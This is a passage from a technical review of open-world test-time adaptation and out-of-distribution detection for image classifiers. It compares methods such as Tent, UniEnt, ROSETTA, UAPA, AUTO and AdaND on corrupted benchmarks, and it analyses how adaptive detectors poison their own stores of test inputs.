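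| Method | Known correct, best threshold | Unknown rejected, best threshold | Known correct, own filter | Unknown rejected, own filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 70.2% | 59.8% | 85.3% | 0% |
| OSTTA | 69.4% | 65.2% | 52.0% | 52.6% |
| SoTTA | 73.0% | 44.0% | 61.4% | 68.0% |
| SAR | 66.1% | 78.5% | 81.9% | 9.0% |
| UniEnt | 65.2% | 89.5% | 68.5% | 77.0% |

Even at the best threshold, rejection lowers accuracy on known images by 15 points for Tent and 19 for UniEnt. A threshold chosen for accuracy alone would reject almost nothing. Tuning on four other corruptions gave the same thresholds as tuning on the test corruptions, so an operator wouldn't need to know the corruption in advance. Tuning does require labelled examples of both known and unknown images.

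Rejecting every image would give an average of 50% over the two rates. OSTTA's filter averages 52.3%, and SAR's averages 45.5%. About nine in ten unknown images passed SAR's entropy filter, which is unsurprising because Niu and colleagues designed it to exclude harmful gradients.

SoTTA's filter, a threshold on the largest class probability, averages 64.7%, but the best threshold that Li and Shelhamer found for the same score averages only 56.7%. These results are hard to reconcile, because a complete search should have done at least as well as the filter. The search may have been too coarse near a probability of 1, in which case the "best" figures are too low for very confident models.

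### Similar and dissimilar unknown classes

The size of the trade-off also depends on the unknown classes. Li and Shelhamer repeated the test with corrupted CIFAR-100 images, which resemble CIFAR-10 images more than house numbers do.

| Method | Accuracy, with house numbers | Accuracy, with CIFAR-100 | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 81.7% | 81.7% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
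| Tent | 85.3% | 87.2% | 70.0% | 77.0% |
| SoTTA | 86.3% | 86.7% | 68.1% | 77.7% |
| SAR | 85.5% | 86.8% | 80.9% | 80.3% |
| UniEnt | 84.6% | 85.6% | 87.2% | 81.5% |

When the unknown classes were similar to the known ones, Tent gained 5.5 points of accuracy over the source model and lost only 0.6 points of AUROC. UniEnt's AUROC lead over Tent shrank from 17 points to less than five. Li and Shelhamer suggest that updates on images resembling the known classes interfere less with classifying those classes.

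They also say that the similar images were harder for every method to reject. Their figures for the entropy threshold support this for UniEnt, which rejected 84.6% of the similar images and 89.5% of the house numbers. But Tent rejected more of the similar images (63.9%) than of the house numbers (59.8%), and so did SoTTA (63.5% compared with 44.0%).

On a stream with no unknown images, Tent was 87.9% accurate and UniEnt 83.8%. UniEnt was less accurate on this stream than on the one with unknown images from CIFAR-100, probably because it still splits the images into two groups and so raises entropy on some known images.

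### Why leaving the model unadapted does not secure detection

An operator who skips adaptation to avoid damaging detection may still get poor detection, as the results on ImageNet-C show. Li and Shelhamer used corrupted ImageNet-O images as the unknown classes. They made half of each batch unknown and did not reset the model between corruptions. The first five rows of the table use a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation.

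| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.2% | 43.5% | 12.0% |
| Tent | 5.6% | 42.7% | 3.0% |
| OSTTA | 38.3% | 43.0% | 23.0% |
| SAR | 26.3% | 41.0% | 14.4% |
| UniEnt | 35.5% | 50.1% | 24.1% |
| SAR, ResNet-50 with group normalisation | 30.2% | 51.7% | 19.8% |
| SAR, vision transformer | 53.7% | 68.5% | 43.6% |

The unadapted network's AUROC was 43.5%, below the 50% of a random ranking, which means that in most pairs of a known and an unknown image, it scored the unknown one as more familiar. OSTTA more than doubled accuracy and left AUROC almost unchanged, so not adapting the network would have lost accuracy without protecting detection.

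How ImageNet-O was built may partly explain this result. Hendrycks and colleagues assembled it in 2021 from images outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, keeping those that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of the 1,000. This selection makes the test especially hard for a ResNet-50, although corruption may weaken this effect. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-50 trained on strongly altered images did slightly better, with an AUROC of 49.6%. The figures aren't evidence that detection is below chance for unknown classes in general.

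The rankings changed again on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. With ImageNet-O as the unknown set, SoTTA had the best AUROC, at 78.0%, compared with 51.4% for Tent and 39.2% for UniEnt. UniEnt had been far ahead on CIFAR-10-C with house numbers, and SoTTA had been last. The accuracies on ImageNet-R were again close, at 38.8%, 41.0% and 39.5% respectively.

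The difference in style may explain this result, since the known images are mostly artistic and the unknown ones are photographs. UniEnt may have misclassified many of the drawings as unknown and raised their entropy. Whatever the cause, the best detector on corrupted images may not be the best on another kind of shift.

### The share of unknown images

Li and Shelhamer also varied how many unknown images the ImageNet-C stream contained. In one test, they mixed known and unknown images in each batch. In another, they inserted one, two or three batches of unknown images between batches of known ones. The table gives accuracy on the known classes.

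| Method | Mixed, 50% unknown | Mixed, 75% unknown | Separate batches, 50% unknown | Separate batches, 75% unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEnt | 35.5% | 32.4% | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| OSTTA | 38.3% | 35.0% | 37.8% | 35.1% |

They conclude that existing methods are very sensitive to mixed batches but largely insensitive to separate ones. The table doesn't support that conclusion for these two methods, whose accuracy depended on the overall share of unknown images and hardly at all on how those images were grouped. When the batches are separate, unknown images don't affect the statistics used to classify known ones. Accuracy still fell by about as much as with mixed batches, so most of the fall probably came from the gradient steps.

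As the share of unknown images in mixed batches rose from a quarter to three quarters, UniEnt's accuracy fell, but its detection AUROC rose from 47.2% to 53.6%.

SAR's accuracy also depended on the network. As the unknown share rose from 25% to 75%, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 18.4% for a ResNet with batch normalisation and from 35.3% to 28.7% for one with group normalisation. It stayed between 53.7% and 55.6% for a vision transformer with layer normalisation. The transformer differs from the ResNets in more than its normalisation layers, so its stability may have other causes.

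A method can also be stable because it does very little. With separate batches, the group-normalised network was 31.4% accurate however many unknown batches came in between. Nielen and colleagues measured the same accuracy for an unadapted network of this type, so SAR may hardly have changed the model.

### Replacing softmax with sigmoid outputs

A softmax classifier has to divide all its probability among the known classes. Li and Shelhamer instead gave each class its own output,

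$$q_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_k}},$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. This sigmoid function turns each logit into a separate yes-or-no probability, and the probabilities need not sum to one. Suppose a fox gets logits of −2, −3 and −4 for dog, cat and horse. Softmax gives "dog" a probability of 0.67, whereas the three sigmoid outputs are 0.12, 0.05 and 0.02, which amounts to "none of these".

The change also affects entropy minimisation. If the entropy is computed separately for each output, its derivative is $-z_k\,q_k(1-q_k)$, as in the earlier two-class example. Gradient descent therefore raises positive logits and lowers negative ones. All three logits for this fox are negative, so they fall, and the model assigns a lower probability to each known animal. If a fox had a positive logit for "dog", the probability of "dog" would still rise.

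Before adaptation, Li and Shelhamer retrained the final layer on the source data, which left accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images at 93.9%. The method therefore needs the training set once, unlike ordinary Tent.

With house numbers as the unknown classes, sigmoid outputs raised Tent's AUROC from 70.0% to 83.0% and lowered its accuracy only from 85.3% to 85.1%. This recovered most of the detection performance that Tent had lost on this stream. But the benefit depended on the detection score. The average of accuracy on known classes and the rejection rate for unknown ones rose from 62.0% to 74.8% when the system thresholded the largest probability, but fell from 65.0% to 61.4% when it thresholded entropy.

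Accuracy fell more on harder data. On ImageNet-R, sigmoid outputs raised Tent's AUROC by five points but lowered its accuracy from 41.0% to 33.3%, and OSCR fell from 29.2% to 24.4%. On ImageNet-C, the new output layer reduced the source model's accuracy from 18.2% to 15.1% before any adaptation. Li and Shelhamer describe the method as a different trade-off and say that a strict improvement may need other outputs or updates.

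### Feature norms and the idea behind ROSETTA

ROSETTA, the method of Zhao and colleagues, starts from the way a classifier computes its logits. Leaving aside a small constant for each class, the logit is

$$z_k = \lVert w_k \rVert\, \lVert a \rVert \cos\theta_k,$$

where $a$ is the image's feature vector, $w_k$ is the weight vector of class $k$, and $\theta_k$ is the angle between them. Adaptation usually leaves $w_k$ fixed. The model can then become more confident by turning $a$ towards one class's weight vector, or simply by making $a$ longer.

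Zhao and colleagues found that minimising entropy increased feature norms, the lengths of a network's feature vectors. They adapted a network on CIFAR-10-C mixed with corrupted images of house numbers, minimising entropy only on images that seemed known. The norms still grew steadily for both known and unknown images. Without adaptation, they stayed stable.

Suppose a dog in fog has logits of 2, 1.5 and 1, and a fox has logits of 1.2, 1 and 0.8. Their negative energies are 2.68 and 2.11, so a threshold of 2.4 accepts the dog and rejects the fox. If both feature vectors double in length, all the logits double and the negative energies become 4.41 and 3.15. The old threshold now accepts both animals, although the dog still has the higher score. Growing norms can therefore make a threshold stop working, but growth by the same factor does not always change the ranking. A fall in AUROC needs a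 further cause, such as faster growth for some unknown images.

Their other argument builds on the sorting errors described earlier. Even the best entropy threshold put about a quarter of the CIFAR-10-C images and a third of the ImageNet-C images in the wrong group. UniEnt applies opposing updates to the two groups, so these images get the opposite of the intended update.

ROSETTA still minimises entropy on the apparently known images, with the marginal-entropy term against collapse, but it no longer maximises entropy on the rest. It adds two losses instead:

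$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{ang}} &= \text{average of } 1 - \cos(a, \mu_c) \text{ over apparently known images},\\
L_{\text{norm}} &= \text{average of } \textstyle\sum_j |a_j| \text{ over apparently unknown images}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the prototype of the predicted class. It starts as the class's weight vector and moves slowly towards the average features of images assigned to the class. The angular loss decreases as the feature vector turns towards the prototype, and it doesn't depend on the vector's length. For a prototype along (1, 0), the feature vector (3, 4) has an angular loss of 0.4. Doubling the vector to (6, 8) leaves the loss unchanged, while turning it to (4, 3) halves the loss. The norm loss shortens the feature vectors of images that seem unknown. It is 7 for (3, 4) and 14 for (6, 8).

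### How far ROSETTA removes the trade-off

Zhao and colleagues added UniEnt, UniEnt+ and ROSETTA to three base methods on four datasets. The table shows four of the twelve comparisons, with accuracy first and AUROC second.

| Base method and dataset | UniEnt | UniEnt+ | ROSETTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent, CIFAR-10-C | 84.3%, 92.3% | 84.0%, 93.2% | 84.3%, 93.8% |
| OSTTA, CIFAR-10-C | 82.5%, 96.2% | 84.3%, 97.4% | 85.6%, 96.1% |
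| Tent, ImageNet-C | 47.5%, 56.3% | 46.9%, 55.9% | 48.0%, 57.4% |
| EATA, ImageNet-C | 49.6%, 58.3% | 51.6%, 59.5% | 50.7%, 60.4% |

ROSETTA had the best accuracy and AUROC in nine of the twelve comparisons, though some margins were tiny, such as 0.01 points of accuracy and 0.09 points of AUROC for Tent on Tiny-ImageNet-C. In the other three, it led UniEnt+ on one measure and trailed it on the other. On ImageNet-C, its AUROC never exceeded 60.4%, so detection there was poor despite the improved trade-off.

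Adding the losses one at a time shows where the gains come from. These results use Tent as the base method.

| Loss | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C AUROC | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 79.4% | 65.4% | 54.7% | 65.0% |
| Entropy on apparently known images, with the marginal term | 85.0% | 81.8% | 59.3% | 86.1% |
| Angular loss added | 85.7% | 85.6% | 60.9% | 86.0% |
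| Norm loss added | 84.3% | 93.8% | 59.2% | 91.8% |

The angular loss raised accuracy on both datasets and lowered AUROC little or not at all, so it reduces the trade-off. The norm loss improved detection but lowered accuracy. With EATA as the base method, the norm loss again lowered accuracy, by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10-C and 0.7 on CIFAR-100-C. ROSETTA as a whole balances accuracy and detection better than UniEnt in most tests, but part of its improvement in detection still comes with a loss of accuracy.

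ROSETTA also relies on an imperfect split between known and unknown images. If it misclassifies a foggy image of a dog as an unknown animal, the norm loss shortens that image's feature vector. On CIFAR-10-C without any unknown images, accuracy was 85.9% with Tent, 83.3% with UniEnt and 84.0% with ROSETTA. On ImageNet-C, also without unknown images, ROSETTA was 1.1 points more accurate than Tent.

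The premise that unknown images have shorter feature vectors is not always true at the start of adaptation. On Tiny-ImageNet-C, using the feature norm as the detection score gave an AUROC of 48.3% on Gaussian noise, the first corruption, so known images tended to have slightly shorter vectors. The AUROC rose unevenly over the stream to 71.6% on pixelation, the second-to-last corruption. Zhao and colleagues do not establish the cause of the initial reversal.

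They also added the losses to AEO, the method for video and sound. AUROC rose modestly, by about three points, in each of four transfers between humans, animals and cartoon characters, and accuracy stayed the same or rose by up to 2.5 points.

In an independent test, Hu and colleagues reran ROSETTA on CIFAR-10-C with batches of 100 images instead of 200 and obtained an AUROC of 85.1%, compared with 93.8% in the original paper. UniEnt reached 92.2% in the same test, close to its published result. ROSETTA's lower figure is near its result without the norm loss, so Hu and colleagues may have given that loss too little weight. ROSETTA's lead over UniEnt therefore remains uncertain.

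### Prototypes combined with uncertainty

UAPA, the method of Hu and colleagues, is meant to improve the split itself by combining prototype similarity with uncertainty. Its first score is one minus the largest cosine similarity between the image's features and a class's weight vector, computed with an unchanged copy of the source model. The other measures how little evidence the adapted model's logits contain for any class:

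$$U = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[\log(1 + e^{z_k}) + 1\right]},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give a $U$ of 0.29, and logits of 1, −1 and −2 give 0.63, although softmax assigns the same probabilities in both cases. UAPA rescales $U$ to run from about 0 to 1 within each batch, takes a weighted average of the two scores and treats images above a fixed threshold as unknown. Because of the rescaling, the least certain image in a batch gets a value near 1 even if every image belongs to a known class.

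UAPA combines UniEnt's opposing entropy updates with contrastive learning, which moves the features of apparently known images towards their class prototype and those of apparently unknown images away from the nearest prototype. UAPA builds the prototypes from the test stream and updates them after every ten batches that contain apparently known images.

For each dataset in Hu and colleagues' tests, the table compares UAPA with the most accurate other method and with UniEnt. The images of unknown classes are house numbers for the CIFAR datasets and ImageNet-O images for Tiny-ImageNet-C, all corrupted.

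| Dataset | Most accurate other method | Its accuracy, AUROC | UniEnt accuracy, AUROC | UAPA accuracy, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | CoTTA | 85.7%, 85.8% | 84.3%, 92.2% | 84.5%, 96.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C | EATA | 61.3%, 87.1% | 59.0%, 88.1% | 60.1%, 93.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | OSTTA | 34.8%, 53.0% | 34.5%, 61.8% | 33.9%, 67.5% |

On the CIFAR datasets, UAPA improved on UniEnt in both accuracy and detection, so it reduced the trade-off relative to that method. On Tiny-ImageNet-C, it had a higher AUROC than UniEnt but lower accuracy. On all three datasets, another method was about one point more accurate than UAPA but had a much lower AUROC.

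UAPA gains less from its better split than from its contrastive learning, which changes how the model learns from the two groups. When Hu and colleagues replaced the split with UniEnt's mixture of two Gaussians and kept the rest of UAPA, the average AUROC on the CIFAR datasets fell from 94.7% to 94.0%. Removing the contrastive learning lowered it to 91.4%.

UAPA also had the highest OSCR at every share of unknown images from 10% to 90%. Its lead over the next-best method was 3.3 points at 70% but only 0.6 at 90%. UAPA added about 0.3 milliseconds per image.

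UAPA's advantage was much smaller when the unknown classes resembled the known ones. In a test that divided the CIFAR classes into 80% known and 20% unknown, UAPA had an accuracy of 74.5% and an AUROC of 64.3%, compared with 73.7% and 62.2% for UniEnt. UAPA's FPR95 was 88.0%, which is too high for a system that needs to reject most unknown images.

These comparisons use one random seed and do not include ImageNet-C. Baseline results can also vary greatly between studies. EATA's AUROC on CIFAR-10-C was 55.4% in Hu and colleagues' test and 84.3% in Gao and colleagues', a difference far larger than most of the improvements reported for new methods.

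### Neural-collapse geometry

*Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2026) bases its method, ReNC, on neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of a large classifier. The features of each class gather tightly around the class average. The class averages, measured from the overall average, spread out as evenly as possible, with a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$ between any two for $K$ classes. For three classes, this means angles of 120 degrees. Each class's weight vector in the final layer also points in the same direction as the class average.

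UniEnt uses the source model's weight vectors as prototypes, which is justified if the model has this structure. ReNC starts from the same prototypes, rejects images with OWTTT's score and threshold rule, and adapts only on the accepted images. Its loss has three terms, which lower the entropy of the predictions on those images, discourage uneven class predictions, and bring features and prototypes closer together. ReNC also moves the prototypes, because fog may shift the centre of each class. Each prototype moves further when more images in a batch are assigned to its class, and stays in place when none are.

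ReNC never raises entropy on rejected images, so it avoids the opposing updates of UniEnt and UAPA. If it wrongly rejects an image of a known class, such as a dog, that image contributes nothing to the gradient. Images of unknown classes, such as a fox, still contribute when they are wrongly accepted.

Lin and colleagues report the share of known images that the system accepts and labels correctly, followed by the share of unknown images it rejects. Because the source model and Tent have no filter, they gave both the same threshold rule as ReNC. Tent adapted only on the accepted images.

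| Known and unknown images | Source model | Tent | ReNC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, house numbers | 63.5%, 90.9% | 70.8%, 82.9% | 77.0%, 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C | 61.3%, 76.6% | 69.2%, 74.1% | 70.3%, 75.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C, house numbers | 26.3%, 91.7% | 32.1%, 95.2% | 41.0%, 78.2% |
| ImageNet-C, house numbers | 11.6%, 82.0% | 17.3%, 78.8% | 36.7%, 97.9% |

In the first and last rows, ReNC improved both rates over both alternatives. On CIFAR-100-C, it accepted and correctly labelled more known images but rejected far fewer unknown ones. Lin and colleagues rank methods by the harmonic mean of the two rates, which rose on CIFAR-100-C from 40.9% for the source model to 53.8% for ReNC. The harmonic mean depends most on the lower rate, so it favours this trade-off. Lin and colleagues don't report AUROC in these comparisons, so it is hard to tell whether ReNC ranked the images better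 or simply accepted more of them.

The result on ImageNet-C looks far better than those for ImageNet-O, but the unknown images were much easier to detect. Lin and colleagues used only random noise, handwritten digits and house numbers, none of which resemble ImageNet's photographs. The theoretical basis is also weaker for ImageNet, because the model seems to be further from the collapsed structure that the theory assumes. The spread of features around their class averages, which is zero under complete collapse, was 0.17 for the CIFAR-10 model, 0.75 for CIFAR-100 and 2.33 for ImageNet. The ImageNet value isn't fully comparable because they measured it on validation images.

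### Keeping more than one version of the model

Some of these methods use a second version of the model alongside the adapted one. OSTTA compares the adapted model with the source model, UAPA takes one of its two scores from each, and CoTTA predicts with an averaged teacher. A frozen source model is appealing because it can't become more confident about foxes during the stream. It can be used to detect them while the adapted model classifies the dogs, so one set of parameters doesn't have to do both.

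The benefit depends on what the extra version of the model contributes. In Li and Shelhamer's test of the filters, OSTTA's comparison of the two models was little better than rejecting every image. UAPA's combination of the two was more useful. Without the source model's score, UAPA's average AUROC on the CIFAR datasets fell from 94.7% to 87.8%, and its average accuracy from 72.3% to 66.0%. Including the score improved both detection and accuracy, which is evidence of a reduced trade-off on those datasets.

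CoTTA's results are less consistent. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, it raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from the source model's 28.2% to 47.7% and AUROC from 49.6% to 55.6%. These results are close to those of Tent with UniEnt, although CoTTA has no step for unknown classes. On Tiny-ImageNet-C, it lowered accuracy from 22.3% to 12.7% and AUROC from 53.8% to 41.4%. Averaging the student's weights over time makes the averaged model change more slowly, but if the student keeps learning from bad labels, the averaged model eventually gets worse too.

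A frozen source model has the opposite limitation, since it never adjusts to the corruption. On ImageNet-C, the unadapted ResNet-50 ranked unknown images worse than chance, so keeping it as a detector would be of little use.

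## Updating the detector instead of the classifier

Since a frozen model cannot improve as a detector, several methods use the test stream to train or correct the detector itself. They use losses and corrections meant to separate known inputs from unknown ones, and researchers judge them mainly by AUROC and FPR95. Accuracy on the known classes only has to stay the same. In most of the tests, the images of known classes are uncorrupted, so the tests leave out the covariate shift that classifier adaptation is meant to handle.

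### AUTO: learning from likely unknown images

*AUTO* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) changes the network's weights whenever an image seems to belong to an unknown class. It processes images one at a time and sorts them by their largest softmax probability, using two thresholds set from the mean and standard deviation of that probability over the training images. For most networks, it treats an image as known if its probability is above the mean and as unknown if its probability is more than three standard deviations below it.

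For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, the mean is 0.998 and the standard deviation is 0.011. AUTO therefore starts by treating every image with a top probability below about 0.964 as unknown. This threshold is strict, because networks tend to be more confident on their training images than on new ones. AUTO lowers the threshold as it finds more images that appear unknown.

Each such image triggers two gradient steps on a weighted sum of three losses:

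- **A uniformity loss** makes the predictions for the image more even across the classes.
- **A memory loss** is the ordinary classification loss on a memory with one image per class. The memory starts with labelled training images, and AUTO gradually replaces them with test images that seem known, using the predicted class as the label.
- **A consistency loss** applies when the updated network ranks a different class first than the original network did. It equals the probability of the new class minus that of the old one, plus 0.2. If the original network's answer was "dog" and the updated one gives 0.5 to "cat" and 0.3 to "dog", the loss is 0.4.

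The table shows what each loss contributes for the CIFAR-100 network, averaged over six sets of unknown images. Half of each stream was unknown.

| Losses used | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 74.3% | 77.5% |
| Memory only | 79.9% | 76.3% | 77.5% |
| Uniformity only | 60.3% | 79.4% | 65.9% |
| Uniformity and memory | 12.5% | 97.1% | 77.6% |
| All three | 11.9% | 97.4% | 77.9% |

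Learning only from apparently unknown images lowered accuracy by almost 12 points, and the memory restored it. AUTO also limits the damage by updating only the last block of feature layers. When Yang and colleagues updated every parameter, accuracy fell to 64.6% and FPR95 rose to 35.5%. On ImageNet, AUTO cut a ResNet-50's FPR95 from 64.7% to 13.5%, but accuracy also fell, from 76.1% to 73.4%.

AUTO needs many unknown images in the stream. With photographs of scenes as the unknown class, FPR95 was 42.1% when they made up 90% of the stream but 77.8% when they made up 10%, little better than the 81.5% without updates.

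Yang and colleagues also ran one test with corrupted images of the known classes, again using uncorrupted scenes as the unknown images:

| Method | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 92.8% | 54.3% | 20.5% |
| Tent | 90.1% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| AUTO | 100.0% | 3.2% | 19.9% |

AUTO scored the scene as more familiar than the corrupted known image in about 97% of pairs. Corruption lowers a network's confidence, so AUTO probably selected the corrupted known images as unknown and trained the network to be uncertain about them. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues treated the corrupted images as unknown, and AUTO's AUROC was 98.7%. AUTO therefore detected corruption very well, but this made it unsuitable for accepting known objects in corrupted images, such as a dog in fog. Yang and colleagues conclude that streams with both corruption and unknown classes need new methods.

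### Correcting the scores with a linear fit

In 2024, Fan, Liu and colleagues, in *Test-Time Linear Out-of-Distribution Detection*, left the network unchanged and corrected only its detection scores. They had noticed that common scores are roughly linear in the network's features. Their method, RTL, fits a linear regression from the feature vector $z_i$ of each test image to its score $s_i$, then uses the fitted value as the new score:

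$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i (s_i - z_i^{\top}\beta)^2, \qquad \hat{s}_i = z_i^{\top}\hat{\beta}.$$

Suppose the network has a single feature, with values of 4 and 3 for two dogs and 2 and 1 for two foxes. Their scores are 4, 1.5, 2.5 and 1, so one dog scores below one of the foxes. The regression gives $\hat{\beta} \approx 0.88$ and new scores of about 3.5, 2.6, 1.8 and 0.9, which put both dogs above both foxes. The correction pools evidence from many images, so individual errors partly cancel.

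With a Wide ResNet and the largest softmax probability as the original score, RTL cut FPR95 from 51.4% to 12.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.2% to 51.6% on CIFAR-100. A variant called RTL++, which discards images far from the linear trend before fitting, reached 43.7% on CIFAR-100. These results use the whole test set at once. An online version, which updates the fit after each batch of 32 images, did almost as well, with an FPR95 of 15.1% on CIFAR-10 and 55.8% on CIFAR-100. But when the original score came from ODIN, RTL made detection on CIFAR-10 worse, lowering AUROC from 91.0% to 86.1%.

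RTL doesn't change the classifier's predictions, so accuracy stays the same. The known images in these tests all came from the ordinary, uncorrupted test sets. Fan and colleagues proved that the regression recovers the correct ranking when three conditions hold: the correct scores are linear in the features, they separate known from unknown images by a margin, and the errors are independent, average to zero and are small compared with that margin. Fog would probably violate the condition on errors. If it lowers the score of every foggy image of a dog, the errors no longer average to zero, and the regression can learn them as part of the trend.

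### OODD: a growing dictionary of unknown features

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *OODD*, a different group from the one behind AUTO, also keep the network fixed. OODD compares a test image's features with a fixed bank of features from training images and with a dictionary of features from test images that looked unknown. Its score is

$$S(x) = \cos\big(z, k^{\text{known}}\big) - \cos\big(z, k^{\text{unknown}}\big),$$

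where $z$ is the image's feature vector and each $k$ is one of its nearest neighbours in the bank or the dictionary.

A fox might have a similarity of 0.78 to the training bank, while an unusual dog has 0.75. If the dictionary already contains foxes, the fox's similarity to it might be 0.90 and the dog's 0.40. Subtracting the dictionary similarity from the training-bank similarity gives full scores of −0.12 for the fox and 0.35 for the dog, so the dog scores higher.

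Once the dictionary reaches its maximum size, a new image replaces the entry most similar to the training bank, but only if the new image is less similar to the bank than that entry is. OODD initializes the dictionary with low-confidence crops of training images, so it is useful before any unknown images arrive.

The table compares OODD with a nearest-neighbour detector that uses only training features. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95.

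| Known classes | Unknown classes | Training features only | OODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | similar | 90.6%, 34.0% | 91.0%, 36.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | dissimilar | 93.0%, 24.3% | 95.8%, 17.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | similar | 80.2%, 61.2% | 82.1%, 57.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | dissimilar | 82.4%, 53.7% | 93.6%, 24.7% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | similar | 81.6%, 60.2% | 85.7%, 53.7% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | dissimilar | 93.2%, 27.3% | 95.5%, 20.9% |

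On the CIFAR datasets, most of the gain was on unknown classes that differ clearly from the known ones, such as digits and textures. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 got slightly worse for similar unknown classes. Accuracy stayed the same in all cases. The known images were again uncorrupted, so these results don't show whether sudden fog would fill the dictionary with known classes, such as dogs.

RTL++ did much worse in the same comparison than in its own paper. On the dissimilar classes for CIFAR-10, it had an FPR95 of 64.3%, compared with 41.7% for using the largest logit. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because the networks and unknown images differed from those of Fan and colleagues, but the benefit of the linear correction may not carry over to other settings.

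### Freezing the classifier and training a separate detector

Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, divide the two jobs between separate sets of parameters. By "noisy" they mean that the stream contains unknown classes. They began by examining why adaptation fails on such streams. With CLIP as the model and the CIFAR-10 classes as the known ones, they let Tent learn from different selections of images:

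| Images Tent learned from | Known images accepted and correctly labelled | Unknown images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 91.1% |
| Only truly known images | 90.3% | 88.8% |
| Images that passed a confidence filter | 88.7% | 70.2% |
| All images | 84.8% | 59.9% |

The filter removed most unknown images at first, but the few that passed often had gradients about ten times as large as those of known images. Updating on these images made other unknown images look more familiar to the model, and since the filter used the adapted model's scores, more of them passed.

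Cao and colleagues' method, AdaND, avoids this by freezing all of CLIP. It trains only one linear layer, which uses CLIP's image features to classify each image as known or unknown. The training labels are CLIP's own accept and reject decisions, made by comparing its largest softmax probability with a threshold set by OWTTT's rule. AdaND uses CLIP's decisions for the first ten updates, then switches to the trained layer.

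OWTTT's rule always divides images into two groups, so AdaND inserts a Gaussian noise image after every eight test images to guarantee that an unknown group exists. On an ImageNet stream without unknown classes, inserting noise raised the share of images that AdaND accepted and correctly labelled from 37.5% to 64.0%. Frozen CLIP with the same threshold rule reached 47.7%.

The next table gives results on streams with unknown classes, averaged over four sets of unknown images. Each cell gives the share of known images accepted and correctly labelled, then the share of unknown images rejected.

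| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP | 53.4%, 82.4% | 61.6%, 86.3% |
| Tent | 53.7%, 64.1% | 64.6%, 82.4% |
| SoTTA | 53.4%, 67.2% | 66.5%, 81.1% |
| AdaND | 62.2%, 88.7% | 71.1%, 92.3% |

AdaND was best on both tasks. On ImageNet, it lowered FPR95, the usual detection measure, from 42.7% with frozen CLIP's score to 16.0%. It took only about 13% more time per image than frozen CLIP.

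AdaND's gain on known images comes entirely from wrongly rejecting fewer of them, because its classifier is frozen. If CLIP labels a foggy dog "cat", AdaND cannot correct the label, whereas adapting the classifier might. Tent's results on truly known images suggest that freezing the classifier may give up some accuracy that better-selected updates could have gained.

Cao and colleagues included artistic renditions (ImageNet-R), sketches and difficult photographs among the known images, but no synthetic corruptions. The unknown images were pictures of textures and ordinary photographs of plants and scenes, so a detector tested on ImageNet-R could partly rely on style to separate known from unknown images.

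They also tried training the detector on its own decisions instead of frozen CLIP's. This worked better on most datasets, but on a few its errors accumulated and performance fell sharply.

### How a detector poisons itself

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) analyses this kind of failure in detectors that store test inputs. A detector with a bank of "known" inputs may accept a fox by mistake and store it. It then accepts other foxes more easily because they resemble the stored one, and the bank gradually fills with unknown inputs. A dictionary of "unknown" inputs can fail in the opposite direction, filling with known inputs such as dogs. Both failures are counterparts of the feedback that makes an adapted classifier collapse.

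Let $\rho$ be the share of wrong entries in the store, and let $q(\rho)$ be the expected share of wrong entries among the next inputs it admits. If the store has $n$ entries after admitting $m$ new ones, the average change is

$$\Delta\rho = \frac{m}{n}\big(q(\rho) - \rho\big).$$

The share of wrong entries therefore rises as long as new entries are wrong more often than existing ones. In Balachandran's measurements, $q$ was roughly linear, $q(\rho) = a + b\rho$, where $a$ is the error rate with a clean store and $b$ measures how strongly past mistakes cause new ones. Balachandran calls $b$ a reproduction number, as in an epidemic. If $b$ is below 1, the wrong share settles at $a/(1-b)$, or at 100% if that value is larger. If $b$ is 1 or more, even a tiny $a$ eventually fills the store with mistakes.

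With $a = 0.02$ and $b = 0.5$, for example, the wrong share settles at 4%. Raising $b$ to 0.95 increases it to 40%, and also raising $a$ to 0.05 increases it to 100%.

Balachandran measured these quantities in 96 settings with images, text and documents. The slope $b$ was between 0.93 and 0.96, just below the critical value of 1, but $a$ was large enough to fill the "unknown" dictionary with mistakes anyway. The worst streams had few unknown inputs, which arrived in bursts, so most batches contained none. The detector still added a fixed share of every batch to the dictionary.

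When at most 10% of inputs were unknown and the unknown inputs came in bursts, more than 90% of the dictionary's entries were known inputs. AUROC fell by an average of 16.3 points compared with the frozen detector. With the bank of "known" inputs, the loss was only 2.6 points. Repeating the experiment with new random seeds gave losses of 11.4 and 2.8 points, respectively.

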